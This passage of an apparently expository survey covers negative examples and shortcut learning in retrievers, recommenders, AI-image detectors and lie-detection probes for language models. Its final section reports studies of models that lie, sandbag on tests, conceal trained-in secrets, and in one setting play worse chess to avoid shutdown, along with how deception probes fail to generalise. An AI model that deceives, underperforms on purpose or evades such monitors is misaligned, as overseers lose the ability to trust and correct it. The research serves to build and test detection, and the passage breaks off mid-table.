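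Zhang and colleagues point out that this problem grows as the retriever improves, because more of its apparent mistakes are correct answers that nobody has labelled. A team that keeps adding them to the training data as negative examples can therefore end up training the retriever to reject correct answers.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have the same difficulty. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2026) note in *Diversity-Augmented Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* that these systems usually record what people click on or buy but not what they dislike. An unclicked item may be one the person would hate or one they have never come across. Common methods use the unclicked item with the highest predicted score as the hard negative, but that is also the item the person is most likely to want.

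### Negatives written by a language model

A language model can write negative examples on request, which should avoid mislabelling. The researchers give it a query and a passage that answers the query, and ask for a similar passage that doesn't. They can also ask for kinds of error that no existing passage contains.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a retriever only on negatives written this way, it almost completely failed, with an average NDCG@10 of 1.71, compared with 62.81 when random passages served as negatives. Adding three written negatives to the 15 mined ones for each query gave 63.05, lower than the 64.65 for mined negatives alone. The mixture helped slightly on one dataset and hurt on the other three.

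Part of the trouble was that many of the written passages were vague or drifted off topic. When the researchers grouped passages by similarity, about 24% of the written ones fell into groups that contained only written passages.

Their other explanation is that the retriever learns a new shortcut. The written negatives have a recognisable style, so the retriever can learn to reject that style without learning what makes a passage relevant. Only 1.1% of the written passages followed a template pattern, so the style isn't just one repeated template. The evidence for a shortcut is that the written negatives lost most of their influence during training. At first, a written negative had slightly more weight in the loss than a mined one. Late in training it had less than one two-hundredth as much, while the mined negatives were still hard. The written passages were not obviously easy to begin with,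 since before training they were closer to the queries than the mined ones.

The shortcut would also explain the collapse. A retriever can fit its training data by rejecting machine-written passages, just as the dog detector could fit its own by rejecting cats. But this language model wrote none of the passages in the collection, so a retriever that has learned only to reject that model's style has no basis for ranking one passage above another.

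Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove both faults. They had the language model list the requirements for answering the query, then write a new passage that fails just one of them, such as by describing the wrong enzyme or year. They also gave it real passages to copy in style. Only 3% of the new passages fell into groups of their own, but training with these passages as the only negatives still gave an average score of 11.45.

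The researchers got better results by mixing three of these negatives with 15 mined ones and adding a penalty during training. The penalty spreads the written negatives over a range of similarities to the query, so that similarity no longer reveals which passages are machine-written. The average rose to 66.55, the highest of the methods they compared. On the TriviaQA dataset, the full method scored 59.02, compared with 56.75 for mined negatives alone, 57.61 for the more carefully written negatives without the penalty, and 57.11 for the original kind of written negatives with the penalty.

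With the style shortcut suppressed, they also varied the number of written negatives on TriviaQA. Adding negatives for only 10% of the queries raised the score by 0.88, and using ten per query instead of three raised it from 59.02 to 60.65.

### Errors outside the pool

Like a random check, mining can find only errors that occur in the pool it searches. In a varied collection of photographs without dogs, the dog detector's false alarms might include foxes and chairs that nobody had anticipated. If the collection contained only cats, the detector would give no false alarms and the loop would end at once.

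A pool can also be less varied than its size suggests. The face detector's 146 million scenery windows came from only 120 photographs, and neighbouring windows overlapped almost entirely. Producing no false alarms on these windows is therefore a much weaker result than producing none on 146 million unrelated images.

A varied pool doesn't help if the negatives keep coming from the same parts of it. To save time, many recommender systems draw a small random batch of unclicked items and use the highest-scoring one as a hard negative. Xuan and colleagues argue that because items cluster by genre and popularity, most of each batch comes from a few crowded clusters, and the system rarely trains on unusual items. Their proof shows only that a random batch is less varied than the most varied batch possible, which would be true of almost any collection. They propose saving the high-scoring items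 that narrowly missed selection, choosing a varied subset of them, and blending these with the hard negatives. They report that this consistently improves recommendations.

The face detector also responded to some hand-drawn faces, although its positive examples were all photographs of real people. Rowley and colleagues counted the drawn faces as correct detections. A team that wanted only real faces would have counted them as false alarms, but would probably never have found them by searching photographs of scenery.

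## Detectors of AI-generated images

The engineers who trained face detectors could find new negatives in any photograph of scenery. A detector of AI-generated images has a harder problem, because many of the images it will have to reject come from generators that nobody has built yet. The concept in this case is "genuine photograph", and the negatives are generated images. (Most papers call the generated class positive, but as with the dogs and cats, this doesn't change which rules fit.)

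### Training on one generator

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested whether a detector trained on one generator's images would recognise those of others. They trained a standard image-recognition network on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, each set divided evenly among 20 kinds of subject. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and the competition improves both.

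The researchers then tested the detector on new ProGAN images and on the output of ten other systems: five more GANs, two image generators trained without a competing network, and one program each for brightening dark photographs, sharpening small ones and swapping faces. They measured its performance by average precision, on which guessing scores about 50 out of 100.

The detector scored 100 on ProGAN and 96.3 on the closely related StyleGAN, but only 72.2 on BigGAN and 67.0 on GauGAN. Data augmentation alters training images at random so that the network can't rely on details that the alterations destroy. Each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being compressed as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. This raised the score to 88.2 on BigGAN and 98.1 on GauGAN, even though the test images had no added blur or compression.

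But augmentation also lowered the score from 93.6 to 63.9 on the sharpening program and from 98.2 to 66.3 on face swaps, so the average over all 11 systems rose only from 90.1 to 90.8. A sharpened image differs from a real one only in its fine detail, which blurring removes. The researchers had no clear explanation for the drop on face swaps. Applying each alteration with a probability of 10% instead of 50% raised the average to 92.6.

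The variety of subjects in the training set mattered more than the number of images. The average score was 81.3 with two kinds of subject, 91.4 with 16, and no higher with 20. Keeping all 20 subjects but discarding most of the images lowered the average much less than removing subjects did. StyleGAN2 came out after the researchers had first written their paper, and the detector scored 99.1 on it without retraining. They concluded that such a detector could work on future generators, provided these used similar building blocks.

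### The "real" class as a catch-all

Many later generators use a different design from ProGAN. Diffusion models, for example, start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested the ProGAN-trained detector on two diffusion models and on an open-source version of DALL-E, which uses another design.

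| Source of the generated images | Real photographs classified correctly | Generated images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

In the last three rows, the detector classifies nearly every image as real, and its overall accuracy is about 52%, close to chance.

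Ojha and colleagues explain this by the traces that generators leave in their images. All the ProGAN images share a low-level trace that the photographs lack, so a network can fit the training data by checking for that trace, without learning anything about photographs. "Real" then just means "no ProGAN trace", which is the same kind of rule as "anything that is not a cat". A diffusion image has no ProGAN trace either, so the network classifies it as real. Ojha and colleagues call the "real" class a "sink class".

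The network learns the two classes asymmetrically because one trace shared by the fakes is much simpler than the full variety of real photographs. When the researchers plotted the network's internal features, the ProGAN images formed one tight cluster, and the diffusion images were mixed with the real photographs in another. *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024) describes the same asymmetry and attributes it to overfitting to the fakes seen in training.

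It is less clear what the trace consists of. Ojha and colleagues point to regular patterns in the fine detail of GAN images, which diffusion images lack, but their examples come from StarGAN and CycleGAN, and Wang and colleagues had found relatively few such patterns in ProGAN's own images.

The cut-off between the classes also caused some of the errors. When Ojha and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best cut-off for each of 19 test sets, average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 76.3%. No one could do this in practice, and many errors remained.

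### Frozen features from a general model

Their remedy was to stop training the features. They used CLIP, a model that had learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and left its weights frozen. CLIP turns each image into 768 numbers. On top of these the researchers put either a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers, or a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the most similar training image and copies its label. (This isn't the same as retraining the last layer of a classifier that already relies on a shortcut, since CLIP's features come from a different task.)

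Training the whole network reshapes its features around the ProGAN trace, and gradient starvation can keep it from learning much else. Frozen features don't change during training, so they still describe many other properties of an image. A diffusion image without the ProGAN trace may therefore resemble the ProGAN images in some other respect.

A further test supports this explanation. When Ojha and colleagues trained the entire CLIP network on the ProGAN data, its average accuracy was 60.6%, below the standard network's 64.7%, so the improvement did not come from CLIP's design. Freezing isn't enough by itself either, because frozen features from networks trained on ImageNet, a smaller collection with one-word labels, worked less well than CLIP's.

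Detectors trained only on ProGAN images were tested on images from diffusion models and DALL-E. The fully trained detectors had an average accuracy of 53% to 58%, depending on the augmentation, while the methods that used frozen features reached 82% to 84%. Frozen features also helped when the detectors were trained on latent diffusion images and tested on GAN images. The linear classifier had a mean average precision of 97.3, compared with 60.2 for a fully trained network.

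### File format, compression and size

A dataset can also contain a shortcut unrelated to how generators work. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) notes that in some collections all the real images are JPEGs, while the generated ones are in a lossless format, which keeps every pixel exactly. A detector can then do well by looking for signs of JPEG compression.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used collection of more than a million images, learned from differences in compression and size between the real and generated images. Removing these differences made the detectors much more robust to compression and significantly changed how well they transferred from one generator to another. Earlier transfer results on GenImage may therefore reflect file handling as much as differences between generators.

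The same file-format bias can distort tests of detectors that need no training. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a method whose AUROC rose after heavy compression, as though discarding detail made generated images easier to spot. Correcting for file format changed this trend, but the large differences between generators remained, so the format did not cause them.

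This shortcut is unusually easy to remove. A counterexample is a generated image saved as a JPEG or a photograph saved in a lossless format, and a program can make either from images the team already has. Saving everything as JPEG is the simplest option, but it may leave a difference, because the photographs would be compressed twice and the generated images only once.

### Accuracy on recent generators

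In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the format difference in this way and matched the real and generated images by subject. Their benchmark covers 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. They tested 15 released detectors on it, then retrained them and others on 12,660 of its images, including roughly 240 generated images per generator. They tested the retrained detectors on a separate benchmark, DailyBench. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of real images classified correctly, followed by the percentage of generated ones.

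| Detector | As released | Retrained | Retrained, on DailyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' network | 96.2 / 9.4 | 83.1 / 86.6 | 48.8 / 83.5 |
| Ojha and colleagues' linear classifier | 54.8 / 50.9 | 77.9 / 79.2 | 14.2 / 91.6 |
| AIDE | 99.3 / 0.1 | 86.1 / 88.2 | 20.7 / 83.9 |
| LTD | 96.3 / 3.7 | 76.4 / 97.8 | 9.9 / 94.0 |
| MAFDNet (Ding and colleagues' own) | – | 89.7 / 87.3 | 74.3 / 65.3 |

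Most of the released detectors classified nearly everything as real. The frozen-feature classifier did not, but it was no better than guessing.

JPEG compression, and not only newer generators, may explain part of the failure of the detectors AIDE and SAFE on AIGI-26. Every AIGI-26 image is a JPEG, and Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, found that even mild JPEG compression pushed both detectors close to chance on older generators.

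Other tests show a smaller decline. *REALIS* (2026) compares two groups of generators using the same real images for both, so any difference must come from the generated images. The average AUROC was 0.86 for the easier group and about 0.75 for the harder one. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the released detector B-Free was about 99% accurate on Stable Diffusion versions 1.3 to XL, 78% on version 3 and 72% on GPT-Image-2. The best of the 12 detectors compared reached 76% on GPT-Image-2.

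Retraining on AIGI-26 brought the 2019 network to 84.8% overall, not far below the 88.5% of the best new design. Its poor result as released was therefore mostly due to its training data. (Some other designs stayed below 60% even after retraining.)

On DailyBench, however, many of the retrained detectors made the opposite mistake and classified most real photographs as generated. The real images in AIGI-26 all come from one collection, LAION-Aesthetics, so the detectors may have learned what is typical of that collection. If so, the positives had become too narrow, and adding images from more generators would not fix the problem. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation.

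### Adding more generators

In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) varied the number of generators while keeping the training set at 100,000 images. They used between 3 and 3,333 generators, all of them latent diffusion models and many of them variants of Stable Diffusion. Performance improved steadily as the number of generators grew and began to level off beyond about 1,000. It improved even on images from GANs, although the training set contained none.

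Training on more types of generator helped more than training on additional generators of the same type. A detector trained on images from 19 hand-picked models of several types did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on images from 4,763 latent diffusion models, with less than half as many images. Combining the two sets worked better than using either alone. The best detector trained on the full collection was 89.2% accurate on 21 generators it had not trained on, compared with 51.3% for Wang and colleagues' detector and 54.0% for Ojha and colleagues'.

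Adding more training images from one generator soon stops improving a detector's accuracy. *MiraGe* (2025) reports that, when all the fake training images came from ProGAN, accuracy rose sharply as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, then levelled off up to 200,000. Adding more generators of one type can make a detector worse at recognizing images from other types. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), a classifier on CLIP features got better at detecting GAN images as more types of GAN were added to its training data, but much worse at detecting images from diffusion models.

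Qin and colleagues argue that adding generators to the training set generally helps at first and then hurts, which seems to contradict Park and Owens. Part of Qin and colleagues' evidence comes from validation images that became more varied as the training set did, so the test may have become harder. But they also compared detectors on fixed benchmarks. Ojha and colleagues' method averaged 77.3% on four of them after training on ProGAN alone, and 59.8% after training on thousands of generators.

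The frozen features seem to explain the difference. CLIP's features separate real images from generated ones well when there is one generator, but with thousands the two classes overlap, and a simple classifier can't create new features to separate them. When Qin and colleagues allowed small changes to CLIP's weights, their own system's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.5%. Park and Owens also found that freezing consistently made their detectors worse. Freezing therefore helps when a detector's negatives are narrow but limits it when they are varied.

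### Adapting with a few images

A team that already has a detector may need very few images from a new generator. *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten additional samples raised average accuracy on GenImage by 11.6 percentage points over earlier methods.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, tested how well a detector adapts to a new generator from a few of its images, using 64 generators, including recent commercial ones. They first trained the detector on 144,000 images, with fakes from ProGAN and an early version of Stable Diffusion, and then adapted it to each of the 64 in turn. With one image from the new generator, the detector caught 76.1% of that generator's output on average. With five it caught 84.2%, and with ten 88.2%. Accuracy on real images stayed at about 97%. The gains varied by generator.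 On Seedream 4.0, a commercial generator, ten images raised detection from 20.4% to only 73.1%.

Besides the ten images, the researchers used 1,000 real and generated images from the original training set to adapt the detector, with a penalty that kept its features for those 1,000 images close to what they had been. As in the face detector's training loop, the old examples help keep the correction from overshooting. Accuracy on the original kind of data stayed above 99.9%, while Wu and colleagues' detector fell to 74.8% on the same test.

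The old images also helped with the new generator. In a test on eight generators, cutting the number of old images from 1,000 to 20 lowered accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, but accuracy on the original data stayed above 99.9%.

In a smaller trial, the researchers adapted one detector to five generators in succession. Its accuracy on GPT-4o images rose from 71.6% to 88.1% when it adapted to them, and to 91.0% after it adapted to two more generators. Adapting to one generator can therefore improve detection of another, but someone still has to notice each new generator and collect labelled images from it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the labelling in *DEDCA*. Their detector combines two kinds of evidence and uses disagreements between them to adjust itself to unlabelled images. It averaged 92.0% on GenImage, whose generators are all much older than those in AIGI-26.

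## Lie detectors for language models

Lie detectors for language models do well on the kind of lie they were trained on but often fail on others, much like image detectors that learn one generator's traces. A lie here usually means a statement that is false and that the model believes is false. A model is lying if it has been told a house has termites and assures the buyer there are none, but not if it repeats a common misconception that it believes. Lies and honest mistakes can look alike in the text, so many researchers use probes to look for the difference in the model's activations.

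### Training a truth probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trained probes on LLaMA3-8B, a small open model whose lists contain 4,096 numbers. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Collect short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The giant anteater is a fish".
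2. Give the model one statement at a time and record the 4,096 numbers that layer 12 produces for the last token.
3. Fit a linear classifier, a weighted sum of these numbers, so that true statements score high and false ones low.

Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's score is the position of its activations along that direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) propose a simpler way to find a direction, which is to take the difference between the average activations of the true statements and those of the false ones.

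Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the information at the end of a statement. They gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some of the model's activations with activations from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing those at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to call the statement true.

### The word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe that was highly accurate on statements like those in its training data. The training statements were all affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann then inserted "not" into such statements and found that the probe failed. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

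That feature could be how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for affirmative translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that had learned to recognise probable text would therefore score very well on the affirmative statements but rank many false negated statements above true ones.

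Model size also matters. In LLaMA-2-13B, true statements of the form "x is larger than y" lay in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the larger 70B version, a common direction separated true from false statements of both forms. A probe trained on only one form might therefore fail on the smaller model but work on the larger one.

Counterexamples are easy to make here, because a program can insert "not" and flip the label while keeping the topic and nearly all the words the same. Bürger and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark's probes, when trained on statements about one topic and their negations, also worked on other topics and new types of statement.

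### Why affirmative statements can't separate two directions

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure by approximating the activations $\mathbf{a}$ of a statement as

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average for the statement's topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, $\mathbf{t}_G$, points from false to true in every case. The direction $\mathbf{t}_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

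| Statement | True? | Sign along $\mathbf{t}_G$ | Sign along $\mathbf{t}_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnodar is in Russia | yes | + | + |
| Krasnodar is in South Africa | no | − | − |
| Krasnodar is not in South Africa | yes | + | − |
| Krasnodar is not in Russia | no | − | + |

The two signs agree in both affirmative rows, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can use either direction or any mixture of the two. Here $\mathbf{t}_P$ corresponds to the background in the two-weight dog classifier, and the negated statements correspond to the counterexamples.

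Suppose a probe gives weight $a$ to the first sign and $b$ to the second. True affirmative statements then score $2(a+b)$ higher than false ones, and true negated statements score $2(a-b)$ higher than false ones. If the weights are equal, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $b$ is larger, it scores the false ones higher.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. $\mathbf{t}_G$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Along $\mathbf{t}_P$, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. Half the training statements were negated, so this experiment doesn't show how few negated statements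 would have been enough.

They then tested whether probes trained on these simple statements could detect lies that the model told in role-play, for instance as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. Their own method, which estimates the general direction separately, classified 93.8% of 104 clear-cut answers correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same kinds of statement. As in the experiments on gradient starvation, the training method affected how much the classifier gained from its counterexamples.

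Their data also contained narrower shortcuts. When they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics. They therefore balanced the topics in their training data as well.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

A truth probe is designed to detect false statements, but a model can deceive someone without saying anything false. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect the intention to deceive instead. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it.

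The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The same statement, such as one about the blue whale, follows both instructions. The researchers ignore the last five tokens, so the probe's input covers "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". Each example is labeled with the instruction the model received, and the probe learns to predict that label from the activations.

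Apollo tested its probe on answers in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading, played a deceptive role or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). It reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

Using a probe as an alarm also requires a threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a mistake in the code Apollo released for setting it. Apollo had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the correction lowered that share to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the other figures, because AUROC measures only the ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold.

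Results on other datasets were much less consistent. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a dataset in which the model was instructed to lie, but 0.374 on factual questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give when asked neutrally.

### Scores below 0.5

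An AUROC well below 0.5, such as 0.374, means that the probe detects something related to lying but usually ranks lies and honest answers in the wrong order. At 0.28, for example, it misorders 72% of random pairs of one lie and one honest answer.

Reversing every score would turn 0.28 into 0.72, but a team needs labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that it should do this. Without them, a detector that scores 0.28 is worse than none, because it flags mainly honest answers.

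A replication attempt posted on a forum in 2026 found reversals of this kind. It used five open models with between 1 and 9 billion weights and trained each probe on one of Apollo's three test datasets. Average AUROC on new examples from the same dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Over 30 tests on a dataset other than the one used for training, the mean was 0.468. This is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing because it averages partial successes with clear reversals. All five probes trained on role-play reversed the ranking on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273.

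This didn't directly test Apollo's result, because Apollo had trained on pairs of instructions. The smaller models also processed the 70B model's answers rather than their own.

Labels can cause a reversal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Some reversal is expected, because false statements counted as honest in training. But a probe that had learned only to classify false statements as honest would have scored near 0, so this one probably also learned something else, such as whether a statement fits the instruction.

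### Following instructions as a shortcut

Models are usually told to answer correctly, so the true answer is normally also the obedient one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes distinguish true answers from obedient ones. They told Llama 3.3 70B to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, then compared the probes' scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

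Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more honest. The one exception ranked most answers backwards in other tests. A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements, following Marks and Tegmark, had an AUROC of 0.105. Including negated statements had corrected one shortcut but not the one that caused these backwards rankings.

The researchers then added a third kind of example, which made up one third of the new training set. In these, an instruction requires the wrong answer. For instance, a prompt tells the model always to say "No", then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supplied both possible answers and labelled "Yes" as honest. The true answer violates the instruction and is improbable, so these examples contradict two shortcuts, treating obedient answers as honest and treating probable answers as honest.

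The table compares the two training sets on the same topics. In the persona tests, the model plays someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The honest answers come from the model's usual assistant role.

| Training data | Persona test | Both answers after the persona instruction | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
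| The same, plus forced wrong answers | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The perfect score on the bracket test isn't surprising, since the researchers designed the new examples to remove that shortcut. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. In the first persona test, only the false answers followed an instruction that set up a persona, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. The second test puts both answers after the same instruction, which removes that clue. An Apollo-style probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on that test.

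Some shortcuts remain. On Gemma 3 27B, the improved probe averaged 0.900 when both answers followed the persona instruction, but only 0.693 when the persona was a wizard from the Harry Potter books. A different probe from Cooney and colleagues, trained on Gemma 4 31B, scored at least 0.99 on all three shortcut tests but 0.171 when both answers followed the persona instruction, so it must have relied on something that none of those tests covered.

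The labels in the persona tests also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual role as an assistant. Someone who thinks a model playing a flat-earther temporarily believes the earth is flat would say it is answering honestly.

### One direction or many

Researchers disagree about what these failures imply. A model may represent honesty along a single general direction, which probes miss because their training data is narrow. Or it may represent different kinds of deception differently, so that each kind needs its own probe.

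Ying and colleagues argue that both general and specific directions exist. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But it did little better than guessing (AUROCs of about 0.55) on the dataset with reversed expectations and on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, so poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that they have no direction in common.

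However, this probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on. If each kind of lie had its own direction, at right angles to the others, the sum of those directions would also separate lies from honest answers in every dataset, but it would fail on a new kind of lie. In a further experiment, Ying and colleagues found several directions that each worked across all their datasets. After removing four of these, they could still find directions that worked on one dataset and hardly at all on the others.

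*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* gives better evidence that narrow data can contain a direction that transfers. It reduces the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to a few principal components, the main patterns of variation in the training data. With well-chosen components, a probe did nearly as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

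Choosing the components is hard without already having the new data. In one experiment, a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast looked like deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best choice of components on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

Natarajan and colleagues argue for specialised probes. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions, which determined what "deceptive" meant, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements.

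They wrote 23 pairs of instructions. Sixteen were about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or partial truth, and the rest were controls. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised AUROC by an average of 0.108 over Apollo's original instructions. On the MASK questions, instructions about lying under pressure raised it from 0.374 to 0.697.

But they picked the winners after seeing the test results, and the best of 23 probes will usually look good partly by luck. The later version of their paper, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reports a gain of only 0.032 for a single probe used on every dataset. Its experiments on synthetic data suggest that a team could get the larger gain if it knew the type of deception in advance, but an auditor looking for unknown forms of deception wouldn't know this. The 16 kinds of deception also don't each need their own probe, since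 six of the probes, including those for white lies, exaggeration and forgery, gave very similar scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97.

### Training on half the kinds of lie

A fairer test of a general detector is to train it on several kinds of lie and test it on kinds left out of its training. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 language models, a more powerful tool than a probe, to read a conversation and answer the question "Did you lie?"

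The researchers collected lies in 12 settings. In one, a chess program gives a worse move after learning that it will be shut down if it plays too well. In another, the model picks an answer because it is marked with a star, then gives an unrelated reason. They trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained kinds, but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model that had no such training.

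Combining datasets didn't improve these results, although von Klinski and colleagues got an improvement from a single new kind of example. These findings can be compatible because more variety doesn't necessarily mean more counterexamples. Suppose a detector can identify the lies in the chess data by a threat of shutdown, and the sycophantic lies by agreement with the user. Combining the two datasets provides no counterexamples to either clue, so the detector can learn both. The forced wrong answers, by contrast, were counterexamples to a known shortcut.

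The successful transfers fit this explanation. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do a text-based drawing task also recognised the chess lies, which involve a similar claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie.

The researchers also suggest other explanations. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case no amount of training could teach it to report that cause. Some of the labels may also be wrong. When they had another language model, GPT-5, review the suspected lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

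### More transcripts of the same lie

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how the number of training examples affects a lie detector. They used Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), which collects lies and honest answers from several open models and covers several ways a model might come to lie. Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing detectors consistently failed on some of these, particularly where the text alone doesn't reveal the lie.

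Goyal and colleagues trained small neural-network probes on 100 to 3,000 transcripts from each of four models. In every transcript, the user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise classified the statement correctly.

Probes given activations from one layer reached an average AUROC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Probes given only the text and the probabilities of its words reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. So on the trained kind of lie, probes with activations and 100 transcripts did better than probes without activations that had 30 times as much data.

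The researchers then tested the same probes on three other kinds of lie from the collection. In these, the model pretended not to know something because the user had said they wanted to cause harm, chose a wrong answer for the same reason, or described itself falsely. With the most data and full access to the activations, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on the new ones.

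Adding transcripts didn't close this gap and usually widened it slightly. Average performance on the new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while performance on the trained kind kept rising. From the smallest training set to the largest, performance on the new kinds fell by only 0.015 to 0.028, depending on how many layers the probe could use. More data did help in some cases, such as Gemma's false self-descriptions.

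On Llama, the probes transferred best to false self-descriptions, which can also involve instructions to lie, and worst to deliberately chosen wrong answers (AUROC 0.49). This suggests that the probes learned more about lying on instruction from the extra transcripts. Every lie in the training data came with such an instruction, so adding transcripts, like adding more cats to the dog detector's training set, only provided more examples of the same kind.

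Hopkins and colleagues saw a similar pattern with fine-tuned detectors. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples of a training set of about 5,000, and the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of lie.

### Models trained to lie

In all these experiments, the lies came from prompts. A more worrying case would be a model that had learned during training to conceal something. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 such models by fine-tuning. One kind assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English.

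They compared four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The first two were the Apollo probe and their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the model's activations while it answers whether it lied. The third uses the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions. The fourth is a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning. The table gives median balanced accuracy, with AUROCs in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

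| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies from fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

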